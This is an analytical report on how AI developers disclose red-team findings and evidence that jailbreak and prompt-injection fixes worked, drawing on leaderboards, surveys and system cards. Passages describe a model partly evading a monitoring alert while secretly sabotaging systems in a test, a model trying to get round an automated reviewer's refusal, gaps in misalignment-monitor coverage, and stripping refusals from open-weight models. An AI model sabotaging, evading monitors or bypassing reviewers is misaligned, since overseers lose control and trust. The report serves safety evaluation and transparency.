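More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and none did on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap far too large to be chance. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. This is also why the choice of baseline on a severity scale matters so much. If jailbroken answers from Grok 4.5 count as an available tool, spending $58 is enough to lower the severity score of a similar jailbreak in another developer's model.

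The dollar figures measure the effort of finding a jailbreak with FAR.AI's own toolkit, not market prices or damage. The zeros cover only fixed attacks, since Version 1.0 of FAR.AI's standard excludes adaptive ones.

The automated grader's errors also make the zeros less reassuring. Timm and colleagues checked it against human labels on 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would appear to work on about 73%, just below the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology the grader missed 33% of successful attacks, so even a jailbreak that worked on every request would appear to work on 67%. The true effect is probably smaller, because a strong jailbreak tends to produce complete answers, which are easier to recognise. Ten expert combinations passed the threshold for biology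 on the older Grok 4.3, but none did on Grok 4.5, even though Grok 4.5's results in the other areas were similar or worse.

In another respect, the results may overstate the danger. Red-teaming experts, not chemists or biologists, labelled the responses. They checked whether an answer was relevant, specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, but not whether it was correct. A model could therefore count as broken after giving detailed instructions that don't work.

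#### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan measures something closer to the invented company's 1%. For chemical and biological misuse, its tracker estimates the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. An attempt can be one message or a longer conversation. Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests, where it has paid participants over $1 million. It keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

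| Model, tested in November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 attempts to get help with chemical misuse would have about a 51% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra at least once, and a 95% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. These rates don't conflict with FAR.AI's zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests covered different models, and FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, whereas Gray Swan counted a single harmful answer as a break. A model can easily have no known universal jailbreak and still give a harmful answer in 3% of attempts.

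Keeping the questions private protects the test but also stops outsiders from judging how dangerous the answers would be. Developers can make that judgment, because they know what their models can do without safeguards and can see how people use them. The developer of GPT-6.2 Astra could combine Gray Swan's 2.9% with estimates of how many people will attempt an attack and what a successful attacker would gain, then publish its reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

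## How often published documents show that fixes worked

A developer that accepts a remaining risk is usually relying on its fixes, so readers need to see whether the fixes worked. The little evidence available suggests that published documents rarely show this. Of five accounts of red-team findings that OpenAI, Anthropic and the outside tester SecureBio published in 2026, only SecureBio's gives results from the same test before and after the fix.

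Five accounts can't represent a whole industry. Two surveys from 2025 cover more developers between them, but neither was about red-team findings.

### What two surveys found in 2025

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues reviewed what six developers had published about their models' dangerous capabilities. They found detailed results both with and without safeguards only from OpenAI, in its system card for the reasoning model o1. The table gives their verdicts, including those added in their July update.

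| Developer and model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed | Detailed |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether the model crossed set thresholds | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Yes, but without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5 | None | Basic |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | None | None |

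Meta's entry is "unclear" because Meta published only one sentence about its weapons tests, reporting no "meaningful uplift" for malicious users. Readers couldn't tell whether the safeguards had been on. Google wrote that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models, but didn't give the rates.

These verdicts are now dated. They are about safeguard comparisons, so OpenAI could have earned its good verdict without retesting any red-team finding. The review also assesses each company in a few sentences rather than scoring it under written rules, so another reader might have judged the borderline cases differently.

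Outside testers did no better at the time. Bowen and colleagues found that these testers mostly worked with models that had safeguards on, possibly because developers gave them no other versions. Access has since improved for at least some testers. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio received versions with all, some and none of the biological safeguards.

The second survey had clearer rules. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. (OpenAI published the o3 report on April 16, although Bowen and colleagues were still describing it in July as something the company had promised.)

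Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could comment before publication. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were only partly met, and 7 were not met by any report. Individual tests met far fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. Reed and colleagues chose developers with unusually detailed reports, so the average report probably met fewer criteria.

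Two of the seven unmet criteria matter to anyone checking a fix. No report fully described how the testers drew out the model's best performance, which an outsider would need to know to repeat the test later. No report specified what evidence would disprove its conclusions about the model's abilities.

Reed and colleagues also found an example of an easy test hiding a change. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Both o1 and o3 scored 59% when they had to pick one right answer from a list, but o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% when SecureBio required them to pick every right answer. A developer that retested a fix only on the easier version could wrongly conclude that the fix had changed nothing.

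The survey left out red teaming because the first version of STREAM doesn't cover it. So neither survey traced any red-team finding to its retest.

### A scale for red-team findings

To count how often documents show that a fix worked, a reader needs a rule for rating how much evidence each account gives. The scale below has six codes, each with an example of what the invented chatbot company might write.

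| Code | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | Nothing |
| Said to be mitigated | "We mitigated the issue." |
| Fix named without numbers | "We added a filter that reads each request." |
| After result only | "With the filter on, 6 of 200 attempts succeeded." |
| Before and after on different tests | "Our staff succeeded in 60 of 200 attempts before the fix. An automated attacker succeeded in 6 of 200 after it." |
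| Before and after on the same test | "60 of 200 attempts succeeded before the fix, and 6 of the same 200 after it." |

The scale rates the published evidence for a fix rather than how well the fix works. A useless filter would score higher if the company published results from before and after mitigation than an excellent filter that the company described in one word.

"Not mentioned" is the hardest code to apply, because readers can use it only when someone else has published a finding that the developer left out. A count based on developers' own documents will miss most such cases and so make disclosure look better than it is.

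### Five findings from 2026

Three of the five accounts come from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. One of these is about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and work through a customer's email, Slack and other tools. OpenAI added an appendix about them on September 29, 2026. The other two accounts are Anthropic's post about the return of Fable 5 and SecureBio's summary of its tests on GPT-6.2 Astra.

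The table's last two columns show whether each account compares results with and without safeguards for the same problem, and whether it describes the remaining risk.

| Finding | Passage behind the code | Evidence about the fix | Safeguard comparison | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cyber jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra | Automated red-teaming: "for which we implemented mitigations" | Said to be mitigated | No | General: some universal jailbreaks probably exist |
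| Older jailbreaks, tried again on GPT-6 Astra | Automated red-teaming: "no material regressions" | After result only | No | The same general statement |
| Weak handling of private information and user approval in dots | Manual red-teaming: new policies, "retested selected scenarios" | Fix named without numbers | No | Yes, with reasons for release |
| Amazon's bypass of Claude Fable 5 | Post on the model's return: new classifier blocks over 99% of cases | After result only | No | Yes, judged minor |
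| Missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio's summary: refusals rose from 2.1% to 100% | Before and after on the same test | Yes | Names ways round the classifiers, without a rating |

Of the five accounts, only SecureBio's gives results from the same test before and after the fix, but it doesn't explain what OpenAI changed. The other four are by developers. Two of them give only the result after the fix, one names the fix without giving numbers, and one states only that mitigations exist. None of the five has all four parts of a complete account.

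OpenAI's 2025 system cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent describe several findings that the company patched or mitigated, but they don't give attack success rates for them. The closest they come is a before-and-after result for Operator's monitor, which doesn't show how many of the attacks would have succeeded.

These counts cover only five accounts in three documents, so they can't show how the industry as a whole reports its fixes, or how Google, xAI, Meta or the Chinese developers do. Even if the four accounts by developers were a random sample, finding none with both results would be compatible with developers publishing both about half the time. The sample also isn't random. OpenAI has three rows partly because it described three groups of findings in enough detail to code, while a company that described none would have no row and would look no worse.

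A code can also make an account look more informative than it is. "After result only" covers both Anthropic's 99% and OpenAI's regression tests, but OpenAI gives even less detail. It reports that older cyber jailbreaks led to no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Systematic variations on those jailbreaks also failed. OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks it tested or how many still worked on the previous model. Astra is a big improvement if most of them did, but if earlier patches had already stopped them all, it has only maintained the existing protection.

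### The best of the developers' accounts

The dots passage has no success rates, but it is more useful than its code suggests. OpenAI had internal and external testers try to hijack a dot or get private data out of it. They posed as coworkers, marketplace websites and other automated agents. Some tried to get outsiders added to internal meetings or data sent from a company address to a Gmail account, and all of those attempts failed.

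The testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in when they asked the user for approval. OpenAI changed the confirmation policies, the instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask. It then retested selected scenarios, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission. It reports that the changes mitigated the problems "in the scenarios we tested".

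That last phrase appropriately limits the claim, since it doesn't imply that the new policies work everywhere. Readers also learn what kind of fix it was, which helps them see where it might fail. A written policy works only if the model follows it, so an attack that makes the model ignore its instructions could get past both the old and new versions.

OpenAI is also specific about the remaining risk. It acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain but argues that release is still appropriate, because attacks typically needed a lot of setup and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several tools. The attacks were also often hard to reproduce.

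The argument is reasonable, but a condition that sounds unusual in a test could be common among customers. OpenAI describes dots as agents "built to handle everything", and people who buy such an agent may well give it permissive instructions.

The other weakness is that attacks that are hard to reproduce are also hard to retest. If an attack worked one time in ten before the fix, it would fail a single retest 90% of the time even if the fix did nothing. It would have to fail about 29 times in a row before the chance of that happening with a useless fix fell below 5%. OpenAI doesn't say how many scenarios it retested, how it selected them or how many times it ran each one, so readers can't tell whether the retest was strong enough to detect a useless fix.

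The same appendix shows that OpenAI can supply such numbers. In one automated test, dots received 50,000 emails, including 16,600 attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. In another, an attacker model kept refining its emails in response to the dots' behaviour, and all 2,638 attempts failed. These attempts weren't independent, because they came from 100 chains in which each attempt built on the last. If each chain counts as a single test, the true success rate is probably below about 3% per chain, by the rule of three. Treating the attempts as independent would give a bound of about 0.1% per attempt.

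These are good results for the product, but they don't fill the gap in the retest. OpenAI doesn't say whether it ran the automated tests under the old or the new confirmation policies. Since no attack succeeded, the tests could have shown an improvement only if some of the same attacks had worked under the old policies.

### The weakest account

OpenAI doesn't name the mitigations for the new cyber jailbreaks or say how many jailbreaks there were. It is still testing those mitigations, so it presumably has some results.

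It reports effort much more precisely. One measured portion of the automated red teaming used an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 23 years of computing on a single Nvidia A100 chip. That figure covers only the model under attack and excludes the computing that the attackers used.

Effort is worth reporting, but readers can't interpret it without knowing how many jailbreaks the search found. Each jailbreak took about 20,000 GPU-hours if the search found 10, but about 1,000 if it found 200. Reporting the count would have given readers some idea of whether OpenAI is succeeding in making universal jailbreaks laborious to find. The count from a second search after the fix would have shown whether they had become harder to find.

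The earlier card for GPT-5.6 has the same imbalance. In it, OpenAI reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, but makes only a general promise to retest the ones that people report. The lower figure for Astra, 200,000 hours, doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less hard, because it covers only part of that work and OpenAI had more efficient attackers by then.

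### Findings that never get a code

Some failures aren't counted because they don't meet the developer's criteria for a finding. OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organisations to look for jailbreaks in Astra. The testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, which made their search easier than it would be for a criminal. OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreaks that met its criteria.

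The criteria are demanding. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies are meant to block, and the jailbroken model had to remain good at the task. The second condition makes sense because some jailbreaks make a model's answers useless. But OpenAI doesn't report how many lesser jailbreaks the four organisations submitted, or whether it fixed any. "None" could therefore mean that they found nothing, or that they found many jailbreaks that each fell slightly short of the criteria.

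Anthropic also limits what counts as a safeguard failure. It published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block, which helps readers tell a failed safeguard from a request that the company had decided to allow. But such limits can also rule out a finding entirely. SecurityWeek reported a disputed Fable 5 jailbreak, and if Anthropic was right about it, there was nothing to fix or retest.

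Both companies have sensible reasons for their rules, but a developer with stricter criteria for which jailbreaks count will have fewer findings to fix and a cleaner record. Developers could remedy this simply by publishing how many jailbreaks testers submitted, how many met the criteria and how many were retested. OpenAI already tracks findings and the status of their fixes during testing, so it could probably produce these figures with little extra work.

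Other failures don't fit the scale because the developer hasn't fixed them. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers gave Astra a real coding task and also told it to secretly sabotage one of the company's systems, for example by switching off monitoring. The test used copies of the systems in an isolated environment. OpenAI's monitoring is supposed to alert its security team immediately to the most serious cases, but Astra had "some success" at avoiding that top-priority alert. OpenAI expects the monitoring to get better at assigning priorities as it develops, but doesn't describe a fix.

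It would be unfair to rank this open finding below one that a company has merely called mitigated. Readers learn that the weakness exists, that they shouldn't rely on the alert, and that a more suspicious monitor, which could see everything the model did, caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI built that monitor for the test without worrying much about false alarms, so its results don't show that a practical monitor could do as well.

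### Better evidence about safeguards

OpenAI's card has much better evidence about what its safeguards do than about whether individual fixes worked. For example, OpenAI placed an old and a new model in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. It counted how often each model caused harm, such as unauthorised payments or leaked data, with and without the confirmation policy that customers get by default.

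| Harmful outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

With all four figures, readers can separate the effect of the policy from the effect of changing models. The policy cut Sol's rate by more than half and Astra's by about an eighth. Most of the improvement therefore came with the new model. If the card had given only the first and last figures, 18.8% and 3.0%, customers could not have told how much the policy helped.

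The effect on Astra also varied by type of harm. With the policy, unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks alongside the rates, so the small differences could easily be due to chance.

A second comparison measures how much legitimate defensive work the ordinary safeguards block. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme loosens the cyber restrictions for vetted security staff. When asked to build a demonstration of a software flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of requests from ordinary users and 92% of those from programme members. The difference also gives a rough idea of what an attacker would gain from a stolen Daybreak account, a risk that OpenAI includes in its threat model.

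The card comes closest to a proper comparison of a fix with Auto-review, a safeguard in which a second model approves or blocks an agent's riskier commands. OpenAI added instructions to adapt the reviewer to dots, then compared versions of the reviewer's policy on the same two sets of requests. One set had 30 forbidden actions in each of six categories, to measure how many the reviewer caught. The other had 5,000 real requests from employees' dots, to measure how often it blocked requests in ordinary use.

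A fix comparison should measure benefits and drawbacks on the same data, as this one does. OpenAI changed the reviewer to suit a new product, not in response to a red-team finding, but it could use the same method to test fixes for such findings. For example, it could have run the dots scenarios under the old and new confirmation policies and published both rates.

#### Comparisons with the previous release

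Most of the card's headline results compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate post about preparing for Astra, OpenAI credits new training techniques for raising the refusal rate on a set of cyber jailbreaks from 59% for Sol to 91.5% for Astra. The card's confidence intervals for the two rates are far apart, so chance can't explain the gap. But comparisons between releases can't isolate the effect of those techniques.

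The card does contain some evidence that the gain extends beyond familiar attacks. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI gives only the combined refusal rate of 91.5%, but to reach it, Astra must have refused at least 83% of the prompts from the unfamiliar attacker, even if it refused every prompt from the familiar ones. So the training probably carried over well.

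The card also shows a changed score for an older model, Sol. OpenAI first reported that Sol tried to get round an Auto-review refusal in 5% of runs. Later in September it slightly updated the test, and Sol's figure became 7.3%. OpenAI properly noted the change and reran Astra on the updated test.

### Better and worse statements of remaining risk

All five accounts mention some remaining risk, but only OpenAI's account of dots and Anthropic's account of Fable 5 explain why the risk remaining from the specific finding was acceptable. The statement about Astra's jailbreaks is much more general.

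OpenAI is more specific about where its new misalignment monitoring doesn't work. The system checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause a conversation. It doesn't cover one of the model's programming interfaces. On another, it can flag some requests but can't link them into a single history or stop the conversation automatically. OpenAI also warns that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. A business customer can act on this information, for example by choosing a different interface.

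Some system cards describe the remaining risk by comparing the new model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5. It says that Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk" and that Opus 5 shows no new worrying properties related to alignment.

Reusing a predecessor's assessment is an efficient way to assess a similar model, but any mistake in it carries over. The rating can also go out of date. Three weeks later, Anthropic was less certain when it rated the risk from misalignment "low" in its Risk Report, which also covers a more capable internal model. Someone who read only the card wouldn't know about the added doubt. A card that borrows a rating should link to its current version.

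### Open-weight models

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the three developers with the weakest verdicts from Bowen and colleagues, all release models that anyone can download. For such models, readers most need results from tests without safeguards, because users control the computer the model runs on and can remove the safeguards.

A before-and-after comparison for an open-weight model can therefore be accurate and still mislead readers about the remaining risk. Suppose the invented company publishes its chatbot for download and fixes the poison problem by training the model to refuse. The attack success rate falls from 30% to 3% on the same 200 attempts. A user then trains the refusals away in an afternoon, and the rate rises to 95%. The 3% result doesn't cover people who modify the model, who are the ones the company had to worry about.

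The company should report all three figures. To get the last one, its testers must try to undo the fix with about as much skill and computing power as a real attacker would have. If they can't undo it, the fix may protect people after release. If they can undo it with little effort, the company should base its statement of remaining risk on what the model can do with no safeguards.

Some fixes are likely to last longer than others. A user can remove a filter that runs alongside the model by leaving it out, and can remove trained refusals with a little work. If the developer kept the dangerous material out of the training data, an attacker would have to find it and teach it to the model, which could be much harder. Developers should therefore name the kind of fix even when they report good results, because two fixes with the same 3% result could differ greatly in how easily a user can reverse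 them.

An open-weight developer also can't recall a model. OpenAI can patch a jailbreak in ChatGPT for every user, but when an open-weight developer releases a safer version, people can keep using the old one, and attackers have good reason to. The "after" result applies only to users who switch. If the developer tests its own hosted version with extra filters, the results also don't apply to the files that people download.

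Open-weight models have a big advantage for this kind of evidence, because outsiders can keep the versions from before and after a fix and run the same attacks on both without asking the developer for access. SecureBio could compare variants of GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI supplied them. With an open-weight model, a university could make the same kind of comparison even if the developer had said nothing about the fix, and could publish every setting so that others could repeat the work.

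When customers can fine-tune a closed model, its refusals can offer little more protection than an open-weight model's. Bowen and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 through its cloud service with no restrictions on the training data, which made the model's safeguards trivial to remove. A developer that sells such a service should test its fixes on fine-tuned versions of the model as well as on the standard one.
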